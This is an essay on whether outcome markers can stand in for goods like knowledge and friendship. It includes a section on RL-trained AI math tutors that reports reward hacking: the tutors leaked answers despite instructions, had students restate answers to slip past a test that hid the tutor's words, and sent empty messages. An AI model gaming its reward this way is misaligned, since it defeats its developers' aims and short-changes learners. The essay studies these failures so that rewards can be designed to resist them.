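A developer could also keep one marker out of training and use it only as a check. Campbell observed that people in Chicago trusted census figures more than vote counts, although officials guarded the votes much more carefully. He thought they were right because votes decided who got jobs and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. But a check is useful only if the developer acts on it, and each time they choose the version of a system that scores best on the reserved marker, they select a little for whatever raises the score, including gaming.

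## A tested case: AI tutors rewarded for their students' results

A group based at ETH Zurich has trained AI tutors by rewarding them for what a student can do after a lesson. The first tutors raised their students' results by giving away answers, so the group changed the test and trained new ones. The students were also language models, which let the researchers run thousands of lessons without waiting months for results or losing participants, but limits what we can learn from the experiment about people.

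### The first reward

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the tutor and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the student. Only the tutor changed during training. They picked math problems that the student could solve alone between 1% and 60% of the time. Each round of training worked like this:

1. The tutor and the student discuss a problem for up to 16 messages.
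2. The student writes eight solutions to the same problem, with the conversation still in view. The share that reach the right answer is $r_{\text{sol}}$.
3. A judge model reads the conversation and decides whether the tutor gave away too much and whether its messages were brief and natural. If every verdict is favorable, $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. After eight conversations about the same problem, the training algorithm makes the tutor's replies in the higher-scoring ones more likely.

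The reward for a conversation is

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\,\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. A conversation that the judge accepts loses nothing, and one that it rejects loses $\lambda$.

Suppose the student gets all eight solutions right when the tutor dictates the answer, and five right when the tutor only asks guiding questions. With no penalty, dictating earns 1 and guiding earns 0.625. With a penalty weight of 0.5, dictating earns 0.5, so guiding earns more. But if the problem is harder and guiding produces only three right solutions, guiding earns 0.375 and dictating earns more again. The penalty weight needed to discourage dictating therefore depends on how well the student does with guiding questions alone.

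The table shows results on 500 new problems, with a different model judging whether the tutor gave away the solution.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate (percentage points) | Dialogs in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Penalty weight 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Penalty weight 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Penalty weight 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Penalty weight 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
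| Penalty weight 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Penalty weight 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

The tutor was instructed never to reveal the answer, but it usually did when there was no penalty. This games the solve rate, since the student could copy the answer from the conversation. The solve rate therefore measures only assisted performance.

The penalty worked fairly well. With a weight of 1.5, the tutor raised the solve rate by almost twice as much as the untrained model and gave away far fewer solutions. But the penalty depends on a judge's rating of the conversation, so although the researchers had replaced ratings with an outcome, they still needed a rating to stop the tutor from gaming that outcome.

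The rating could also miss mathematical errors. In the paper's example of good guidance, someone meant to square a number on a calculator but pressed the square-root key and got 9. They must have entered 81, so the correct answer is 6,561, but the tutor leads the student to 81, calls this perfect and praises the student for working it out alone. Neither of the judge's two prompts includes a check of the tutor's mathematics. The solve rate should catch this kind of mistake, so each measure covered something the other missed.

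### A harder test

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) argue in *The Assistance Dilemma* that the test was at fault. The student retried the problem it had just discussed, with the tutor's words still in view, so the tutor could most easily raise the score by stating the solution. They made three changes.

The student now gets a new problem that requires the same method. For example, a student taught to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 is tested on 34,034. An AI model wrote the variants, and the researchers kept each one only if the model got the same answer when it solved the problem again from scratch.

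The test also hides everything the tutor wrote, so the student sees only its own messages from the lesson.

Finally, a judge model applies two pass-or-fail checks. Everything the tutor says must be correct, and the tutor must not give away the solution. Naming the key method before the student has tried anything counts as giving it away, even in a question. A tutor that fails either check gets a reward of −0.2, however well the student does.

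A tutor that passes both checks earns the student's normalized gain, with a discount if its messages are too long:

$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the student's chance of solving the new problem without a lesson, and $p_{\text{post}}$ is the chance afterwards. For a student who goes from 25% to 55%, the gain is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40, so the lesson closed 40% of the gap to a perfect score. Going from 70% to 82% is also a gain of 0.40. If the student gets worse, the reward is simply the drop. The researchers measure $p_{\text{pre}}$ before the conversation starts, so the tutor can't inflate the gain by making the student look weak at first.

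### Why the tutor kept telling

To see what each change did, Macina and colleagues trained their smallest tutor again with one change removed at a time.

| Version of the smallest tutor | Normalized gain | Dialogs in which the tutor handed over the solution |
|---|---|---|
| All three changes | 0.25 | 31% |
| Without the judge's checks | 0.23 | 61% |
| Without the new problem | 0.23 | 47% |

(Without the hidden messages, the gain was 0.24, but 40% of those dialogs ran out of space, so their handover rate isn't reliable.)

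The harder test had removed the reward for telling, but the tutor without the checks still told in 61% of dialogs. According to the paper, training only discourages behavior that lowers the reward, and telling didn't lower it.

Telling students the answer did no harm even though the test hid the tutor's words. During development, one tutor stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which put the answer in the student's messages, which the test didn't hide. The correctness check now also rejects this. Other tutors sent messages with no content and were rewarded for whatever the student worked out alone.

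The student's own attempts generally seem to account for much of the gain. Before any tutor training, Qwen3-14B gave away the solution in 98% of dialogs, and the gain was 0.19. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 5%, and the gain was 0.21. A developer who saw only the gains would have thought the two models were about equally good teachers.

A tutor may have no reason to withhold solutions from a simulated student who does just as well on a new problem after being told the solution to the old one. The case for withholding them comes from human students, such as the programming students who took solutions from ChatGPT and could then answer fewer questions about their own work. The checks therefore add the researchers' own belief about human learning, which is reasonable but which the simulated test can neither confirm nor refute.

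The verdicts also depend heavily on the judge. In the 2025 study, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave away the solution in 29.3% of dialogs. In the 2026 study, the same model did so in 93%, and the tutor the group had trained from it in 2025 did so in 83%. The setups differed in other ways, but a stricter definition of giving away the solution probably explains much of the gap.

Because the gains distinguish tutors so poorly, Macina and colleagues base their claims about teaching quality on separate benchmarks, where AI models rate the tutors' replies. On one of these, the rating model scored the smallest tutor's reply above a human teacher's 78% of the time, up from 30% before training. When the tutor was trained without the new-problem test, the figure was only 56%. So the harder test seems to have improved the teaching, although the evidence is again a rating, and the researchers trained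 each version only once.

### Help that the tutor never withdrew

A good human tutor gives less help as a student improves, and eventually sets problems for the student to do alone. After training, Macina and colleagues' largest tutor asked for justification more than twice as often (21.8% of its teaching moves, up from 9.0%) and explained much less (3.9%, down from 18.5%), but the share of moves that assigned independent work fell to 0.0%.

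Withdrawing help benefits students over several problems, as they learn to start without a prompt. In this training, however, each dialog covers one problem and the test follows immediately. A tutor that leaves the student to work alone uses up a message that could have held a useful question, and any benefit would come after the reward is determined. The checks couldn't preserve the habit of withdrawing help either, because they only forbid bad moves.

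The same thing could happen with human students, because every outcome marker is measured for the last time at some point. If a developer rewarded a tutor for test scores after a month, nothing in the reward would preserve habits that help only after a year. Testing later would help, but it would also bring back the problems of delay and dropout.

### Students without a memory

A later test couldn't measure retention in these simulated students, because a lesson doesn't change the student model itself. The model does better on the test only because it can read the conversation, or its own half of it. Without that text, it would be no better at math than before the lesson. The normalized gain therefore measures how useful the student's messages are as notes. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a real test of learning would come later and use different problems.

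The simulated student may also make the wrong kinds of mistake. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models could predict what real middle-school students would say next in online math lessons. GPT-4.1, given a prompt adapted from the 2025 tutor study, reproduced only about 2% of the students' mistakes and gave too many correct answers overall. Even with a summary of how the student behaved in that same lesson, it reproduced only 19% of the mistakes. Smaller models trained on real lessons sounded much more like students but reproduced at most 8%.

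Predicting a particular student's next mistake would be hard for a human teacher too, and GPT-4.1 is a much stronger model than the one playing the student in either tutor study. Macina and colleagues also avoid some of the problem by not asking their student model to act confused, so its mistakes are real. But a tutor that gets good at fixing a language model's mistakes may not be good at fixing a thirteen-year-old's.

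A more promising approach is to build the simulated student from a real student's records. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for chess players, English learners and math students. Its chess simulators predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 role-playing the player. The paper also measures how well the simulators respond to teaching, but it scores them on reaching the correct answer rather than on matching what the real student would have done after the advice. A simulator that always followed good advice would therefore score perfectly, even though real students often don't follow it.

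Yang and colleagues then used a simulator to train a chess tutor. Human experts rated this tutor above one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. The study did not measure whether the tutor made anyone better at chess.

### Evidence from human learners

Neither of the ETH studies tested its tutor on people, which is common in the field. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of AI tutoring and found that ten measured human learning directly. Only one of these ten tested transfer or delayed retention.

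*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) provides the closest classroom evidence, from a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in British schools. Its AI tutor was LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, and human tutors checked every message before it was sent. Students who got a question wrong talked to a tutor and then tried again. With the AI, 93.0% got the same question right, compared with 91.2% with a human tutor alone. On the first question of the next topic, 66.2% got it right after working with the AI and 60.7% after working with a human tutor alone. The true difference on that question could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 points in favor of the human tutors to 12.4 points in favor of the AI. Retrying the same question is much like the ETH group's first test, and with real students it also did little to separate the tutors,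 because nearly everyone passed.

The trial also showed that an AI tutor can frustrate students, a problem missing from the simulated lessons because simulated students don't get bored or leave. The human tutors changed about a quarter of the AI's messages, and 44.3% of those changes adjusted the pace, usually to stop students from getting exasperated. One tutor described children who had the right answer, faced yet another question about why it was right, and asked if they could go. Training raised guiding questions from 23.2% to 41.4% of the largest ETH tutor's moves, so that tutor might well frustrate real students more than the untrained model would.

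*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models as tutors in a paid study of 2,383 students from all majors, using new questions in the style of the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. After an hour with an AI tutor, students improved about 6 percentage points more on an unaided test than students who had watched unrelated videos, and about as much as students with human tutors. Some models matched the human tutors even though experts had ranked their lesson plans and practice problems low. Perhaps the experts' idea of good teaching has little to do with learning, or perhaps a test right after a single hour is not sensitive enough to show the difference. The study had no later test that could distinguish between these explanations.

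The best evidence that optimizing for learning helps people comes from a trial in which an algorithm chose practice problems but didn't train the tutor's conversation. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. All students had the same chatbot. For a random half, the algorithm set the difficulty of each new problem, using their chats and code to estimate what they had mastered. The other half worked through a fixed sequence.

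Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an in-person exam without AI, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The algorithm planned several problems ahead, which the ETH tutors had no reason to do. It also aimed to raise its own estimate of students' mastery, and the researchers kept the final exam as a separate check. The algorithm could have gamed that estimate, but doing so wouldn't by itself have raised exam scores.

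## Whether a marker can capture what makes the good valuable

Even if every user answered the follow-up, the tests came late enough and nobody could game them, a perfect score might still show only that a person has something that usually comes with friendship or knowledge.

### Signs, effects and parts

At a concert, playing the notes is part of the performance, the applause is an effect of it, and a full parking lot beforehand is a sign of it. We can infer a performance from any of these, but an audience can clap for a recording, and a parking lot can fill up for a football game.

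Taylor (2015), in *The markers of wellbeing*, draws a similar distinction for things that governments might measure. A marker can be part of well-being, help to produce it, or merely indicate it. Taylor warns against aiming policy at a mere indicator. Suppose people who smile a lot tend to have better lives, but smiling does nothing for them. Counting smiles would then be a reasonable measure of well-being, but a drug that made people smile involuntarily would raise the count without making anyone better off.

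Remembering is plausibly part of knowing. Someone who can no longer state, use or recognize a theorem doesn't know it now, even if they knew it last year. The test score is an effect of remembering, but it also depends on how well the student reads and how well they slept.

It is harder to say whether returned help is part of friendship or only an effect of it. If friendship is something that friends do together, helping is part of it, as making moves is part of a chess game. On Pettit's account, friendship is a readiness to help, so the help itself is only an effect, and a friendship lacks nothing if neither friend ever needs help. The motive matters on both views. A ride to the airport can be part of a friendship if the driver offers it out of concern for the passenger, but not if the driver is a con artist.

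Higher well-being is usually an effect of friendship or knowledge. Even if friendship is also part of well-being, as objective-list theorists hold, a mood questionnaire would detect only the effect.

| Marker | Relation to the good | If a developer raises it without the good |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering | Part of knowing | The person still has something real, perhaps with no idea why it is true |
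| Returned help | Part of friendship when it comes from concern | The person gets the help but no friend |
| Raised wellbeing | Usually an effect | The person feels better for some other reason |

### The argument from hollow duplicates

A critic of outcome markers could argue as follows:

1. Friendship and knowledge have final value, so they are worth having apart from their effects.
2. That value depends on features such as a friend's motive, concern for this particular person and, for knowledge, the right connection between a belief and the truth.
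3. Whatever fixed set of outcomes we choose, something without those features could produce all of them.
4. So two cases could match on every outcome although only one has the value, and the outcomes don't capture it.

We can call the matching case a hollow duplicate. The actors in Elder's thought experiment are hollow duplicates of friends, and a student with a complete answer key is a hollow duplicate of one who knows the subject, at least for the questions on the key.

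Concern for a particular person is separate from having a good motive. A hospital volunteer might be sincerely kind to whoever is in bed 4. If you moved to bed 5, the kindness would go to the next patient in bed 4. You would have had something valuable, but most people want their friends to keep caring about them after they move.

### Whether only the effects matter

The quickest way to reject the argument is to deny that these goods have final value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a comparison by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski that makes this tempting. A good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine, since all we wanted from the machine was good coffee. If true beliefs are like cups of coffee, it doesn't matter how you came by one. (Zagzebski uses the comparison against a particular theory of knowledge, and doesn't conclude that knowledge is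 worth no more than true belief.)

Dutant's *In Defence of Swamping* (2013) suggests that knowledge may seem better than true belief only because people confuse value with expected value. If a true belief scores 1 and a false one 0, a belief from a source that is right 95% of the time has an expected value of 0.95, and one based on a coin toss has an expected value of 0.5. It makes sense to prefer the more reliable source before knowing whether either belief is true. But if both turn out to be true, each scores 1, and the feeling that one is still better may be left over from the earlier comparison.

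This is a good explanation of some intuitions about knowledge, but it works less well for friendship. In Elder's thought experiment, you know before choosing that the actors will never let you down, so the two lives have the same expected effects. If people still prefer the real friends, they can't be confusing value with expected value, unless they don't quite believe the actors are that reliable.

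Something can have final value, meaning value for its own sake, because of its history. The standard example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. People value it for its own sake, and more than an exact replica, although the only difference is who owned it. This answers a different worry, that two things which are alike in themselves should be equally valuable.

Some philosophers think that part of the value of knowledge lies in how the person came to believe the truth. An archer who hits the target through skill has achieved something. If one gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back, the arrow still hits the target, but the archer deserves much less credit. On this view, knowing is like the skilled shot, and a lucky true belief is like the one that the wind corrected.

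Nobody could tell Diana's dress from an exact replica by examining the fabric, so a careful buyer would ask for photographs and receipts. Similarly, evidence of how a student reached an answer, or how two people became friends, can reveal things that later outcomes don't. A developer who labels cases by outcomes alone discards this evidence, even though some of it is in a tutor's chat logs.

If only effects matter, outcome markers are the right kind of evidence, although any fixed set would leave out effects that nobody measured or that came later. But on this view, as on the hedonist's, an undetected flatterer's friendship isn't hollow, so the markers do better mainly because there is less hollowness to detect.

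### Which features the value depends on

The right connection to the truth is hard to specify exactly. Suppose a visitor to Chicago asks the first adult she sees for directions to the Sears Tower and gets correct ones. We would normally say that she now knows the way, though most of the credit belongs to the stranger. So knowledge doesn't always seem to require much of an achievement on the knower's part.

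In another well-known case, a man looks at a real barn in a district where, unknown to him, all the other barns are fakes. Until recently, many philosophers held that he doesn't know he is looking at a barn, because he could easily have been wrong. But in one study that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, over 80% of participants said he does know, and in another, most professional philosophers said the same.

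The critic can accept all this, because the argument requires only that some connection to the truth matters. A developer has a bigger problem, because they need a label for the man at the barn and different people would give different labels.

Mixed motives also make friendships hard to classify. A man might start visiting his elderly neighbor in the hope of an inheritance, then grow fond of her while still hoping for the money. The friendship is partly genuine, so neither "genuine" nor "hollow" describes it well.

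### Whether a duplicate could match every outcome

We can easily imagine a hollow friendship that matches a real one on every outcome, such as one with a fair-weather friend whose loyalty is never tested. Hollow knowledge that matches the real thing is harder to imagine if the examiner isn't limited to a fixed set of questions. A student who keeps solving new problems and explaining each step has most of what we mean by understanding, and may fall short only in how they acquired it, like Grimm's student who learned from a lucky explanation.

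New tests help less with friendship because they only show us more behavior, and the critic argues that we value more than behavior. Outcomes therefore capture more of what matters about knowledge than about friendship.

### Sorting cases without capturing the good

A developer could accept the whole argument and still use the marker. A label only has to be correct, and a marker can sort cases correctly without being what makes them valuable. We can use a thermometer to find out who has a fever, even though the height of its mercury isn't heat. How much hollow duplicates matter then depends only on how common they are. If one apparent friendship in a thousand is a perfect fake, a marker that misses it can still be right about the other 999.

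This is a good reply when the developer uses the marker on the kinds of cases where it has worked before. Suppose a marker passes 90% of genuine friendships and only 1% of hollow ones. Among 1,000 ordinary friendships, 800 of them genuine, it will pass 720 genuine ones and 2 hollow ones, so more than 99% of the passes are correct.

Suppose the developer uses the same marker to choose among 1,000 versions of an app that introduces people to each other. Only 10 versions lead to genuine friendships, and the other 990 to hollow ones. The marker will pass 9 of the good versions and about 10 of the bad ones, so more than half of the passes are wrong. The marker is exactly as accurate as before and nobody has gamed it, but the developer has searched through far more ways to be hollow than ordinary life contains. If the developer then makes 1,000 variations on the versions that passed, the bad ones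 will be variations on whatever let hollow versions pass.

For this reason, optimization weakens the reply even before anyone games the marker. In *Valid for What?*, Larroulet Philippi (2021) questions whether a measuring instrument can be unconditionally valid. The app example shows why a developer should ask the same question, since a marker that is good enough for checking an existing tutor may not be good enough for training the next one.

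Taylor recommends finding out why a marker usually works, and taking special care where that reason may not apply. Making sacrifices to help someone usually indicates friendship, because few people do so for someone they don't care about. If an app pays people to help, that reason no longer applies, and the developer should stop using the marker without waiting for bad results.

A developer can also check whether a rise in the marker comes with the other improvements we would expect. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) applies this idea to coaching. When coaching raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test, the test is still measuring something real if their thinking in school also improves, but it is a poor measure if only the scores improve. After each round of training, a developer could likewise check whether a tutor that raises test scores also helps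 students in their next course.

### Circular validation

Someone has to choose the markers and check them against cases that people already consider genuine. This looks circular, because a developer could just use human judgment if it is good enough to check the markers, and if it isn't, the markers may reproduce its mistakes. The researchers who inferred friendships from phone records had this problem, since they scored the records against people's own lists of friends.

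Psychologists have the same difficulty with traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. They call such a trait a construct, and a test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the trait. Cronbach and Meehl argue that researchers need this idea whenever no available standard is fully adequate. Otherwise they would have to check each standard against a better one, and so on forever.

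They check many predictions instead of one, because no single result can settle what a test measures, but few explanations fit all the results. Suppose students' scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or how much students care about academic success. If scores also correlate with how tense other people find the students and how badly a painful shock disrupts their thinking, anxiety becomes more plausible. If scores have almost nothing to do with the students' career aims, concern for academic success becomes less plausible.

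Researchers can sometimes put limits on how much of a test is about the right thing. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a creativity test that correlates at 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, which they assume has nothing to do with creativity. It also correlates at 0.60 with a practical problem that does require creativity. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common:

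$$0.60^2 = 0.36 \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.40^2 = 0.84$$

So roughly 36% to 84% of the variation in the test reflects creativity. The lower figure is tentative because the test and the practical problem might share something besides creativity. We could do the same with a count of favors. If it correlated at 0.40 with the recipient's wealth, at least 16% of the variation would reflect wealth rather than friendship. But this assumes that friendship has nothing to do with wealth, which someone has to decide before doing the calculation.

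### How measurement can correct judgment

The history of the thermometer is the best evidence that this circle can be escaped. People first judged temperature by touch. They noticed that mercury expanded in things that felt hotter, and at first their only reason to trust the mercury was that it matched what they felt. But observers agreed more closely about the mercury than about how hot things felt, and the melting point of a substance hardly varied between samples. Physicists later worked out why heat makes mercury expand. By then, people trusted the thermometer when its reading conflicted with what they felt.

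Cronbach and Meehl think the same thing happened with Binet's intelligence scale. Psychologists first accepted it because its scores matched teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, a psychologist would look for what was distorting the teachers' judgment or holding the child back. This example is less reassuring than the thermometer because teachers may notice things the test leaves out, and psychologists had no theory of intelligence as good as the physicists' theory of heat.

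Judgments about friendship could improve in a similar way. Researchers might start with clear cases, such as convicted con artists and friends who have nursed each other through illnesses. They might find that the friends keep track of each other's needs even when they can't help, and that the con artists mostly don't. If a charming man whom everyone trusted lacked this marker, the researchers would have reason to look into his finances, but if a loyal friend with a bad memory lacked it, they would have reason to change the marker.

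This works only if people share roughly the same idea of what they are measuring. If you think aggression means attacking people and a colleague thinks it includes hidden resentment, evidence that convinces your colleague a test measures aggression may convince you it doesn't. Likewise, someone who thinks reliable behavior is enough for friendship will accept markers that someone who requires real feeling will reject.

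When a prediction fails, the data don't show what to change. Suppose people who score high on a friendship marker are no happier than people who score low. The marker may be bad, the study may be bad, or friendship may not make people much happier. A researcher who always blames the theory can defend any test. Cronbach and Meehl warn that "this way lies delusion" unless the researcher goes on to test a better theory.

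### What the statistics leave out

Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, defend construct validation in principle but think well-being researchers apply it badly. These researchers check whether a questionnaire correlates with things that seem relevant, such as money, health and relationships. But almost everything seems relevant to well-being, so two questionnaires that disagree can both pass.

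People's evaluations of their lives correlate more closely with material prosperity, while their reports of feelings correlate more closely with whether they had friends to count on, learned something new or were treated with respect. Some researchers prefer life evaluations because they respond more to things like income and good government. Alexandrova and Haybron ask why a better measure of well-being should respond more to those things. A developer who wanted to detect friendship and learning might well prefer the questions about feelings, but correlations can't show which preference is right.

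Choosing questions by statistics can also produce an odd set. One popular mood questionnaire has items for feeling alert and attentive, but none for feeling joyful, sad or anxious. Its designers began with a long list of English words for moods and used statistics to shorten it, without considering which moods matter most to a good life.

Alexandrova and Haybron propose that researchers also check "normative validity", meaning whether a measure reflects what matters about the thing it measures. For a friendship marker, researchers would check whether it is sensitive to motive and count it as a flaw if it isn't. This would make the judgment about what matters explicit. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that few researchers even follow the original 1955 recommendations, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

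Taylor tries to avoid disputes about the nature of well-being in public policy by using only markers that everyone accepts. For example, hedonists and objective-list theorists disagree about whether supportive relationships are part of well-being or only a cause of it, but both can agree to measure them. *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* argues that such attempts fail, and Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues (2024), in *Wellbeing public policy needs more theory*, also think the field has too little theory. Taylor's approach seems reasonable for deciding what a government should measure. It is less useful for labeling friendships, because hedonists and objective-list theorists disagree about the pleasant flatterer who is never found out, which is the case that matters here.

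### What measurement can't revise

The thermometer changed people's ideas about heat as well as how they measured it. Lange and Grünbaum (2023) point out in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* that validation requires openness to this kind of change in theory. Validation can make us more confident in a measure only because the theory behind the measure could have failed too.

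Lange and Grünbaum imagine researchers who think that students do well when they develop their talents, and who measure this with questions about self-discovery. The theory predicts that students with high scores will have better emotional health, but they don't. A rival scale based on pleasure fits the other data better. Many scientists would start to doubt the theory. But some philosophers hold that careful reflection alone can show what is good for a person, and they would see no reason to change their minds. Lange and Grünbaum conclude that construct validation can't answer a skeptic who holds this view.

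Data can correct our beliefs about how people who care about their friends behave, such as whether they return favors promptly, but it can't settle whether caring matters. A hedonist and Elder could accept the same study of flattered people and still disagree about what those people lack. So judgment and measurement can correct each other about which friendships are genuine, but much less about why that is worth knowing.

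When markers conflict, a person also has to judge how much weight a formula should give each one. Suppose one friendship scores 9 out of 10 for returned help and 4 for wellbeing, and another scores 5 and 7. With equal weights, the first averages 6.5 and the second 6.0. If help counts for 30% and wellbeing for 70%, they score 5.5 and 6.4, so the second ranks higher.

Outcome markers therefore move human judgment earlier, to the design of the measure. This is often an improvement, because the designer isn't talking to a flatterer, can take months to decide and can publish the reasons for others to criticize. The ETH researchers' rule against giving away solutions was a judgment of this kind. But a designer's bad decision affects every label, not just one as a user's bad rating does.

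### When people adopt the marker as their goal

So far the marker has been a tool for developers, but users may also see their scores. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a relative who went on a long European vacation with two old friends who wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends skipped the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and canceled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goal. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but they had a clear number for steps and no such number for the other two.

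In value capture, a person whose values are rich, subtle or still developing enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, usually a number, and "the simplified version takes over," as Nguyen puts it in an interview in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026). This can happen without anyone cheating, and the person may even choose the simpler version, because a number is motivating and makes success easy to see.

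A good outcome marker for friendship would let someone build a Friendbit, say an app that gave you a weekly score for favors returned and messages answered. You might still say that you value your friends for who they are, while using the score to judge how each friendship was going. Nguyen calls this "application capture", because the score replaces the standards you apply to particular cases without changing how you describe your values.

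Value capture does more damage to friendship than to knowledge. A student who studies only to raise a test score can still learn some chemistry. But if you visit a friend in the hospital to protect your score, the marker will correctly record a visit that lacks the concern that made such visits valuable. Pursuing the marker can therefore make a genuine friendship hollow without changing the outcomes.

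Warnings don't reliably prevent this. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, with a long report on how much the ranking left out. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to improve their rank, although a higher rank brought no concrete reward. Institutions can be captured too, so a company that starts with a careful idea of friendship may end up caring mostly about its friendship score.

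Nguyen thinks better metrics would help only to a limited extent, because an organization needs a number that works the same way everywhere. People in England once measured land in hides, each being enough land to support a family. This was useful to know, but only locals could work it out because it depended on the soil and weather. An acre is the same everywhere but doesn't show whether a family could live on it. A friendship score for millions of users would have to be more like an acre, so it couldn't allow for two brothers who never do each other favors but have talked every Sunday for forty years.

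Nguyen doesn't think we should avoid scores altogether. Shared targets can be worth their drawbacks when many people have to act together, as with vaccination. A score can also help one person who knows what they want but keeps failing to do it. Someone who wants to feel healthier might aim for a number of steps each day, but keep the step count from replacing that goal by checking every few months whether their body feels any better. If it doesn't, they can try something else.

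Someone who keeps putting off Spanish practice could use points from a language app in this way, and check whether the points reflect real progress by talking to a Spanish speaker. Someone who keeps neglecting an old friend could set a target of one call a week. Nguyen has heard many people say that they put on a Fitbit for their health and realized years later that they had forgotten everything except the steps, so it would be wise to decide at the start when to review the target. If the caller has begun hanging up as soon as the call counts, it is time to drop the target.
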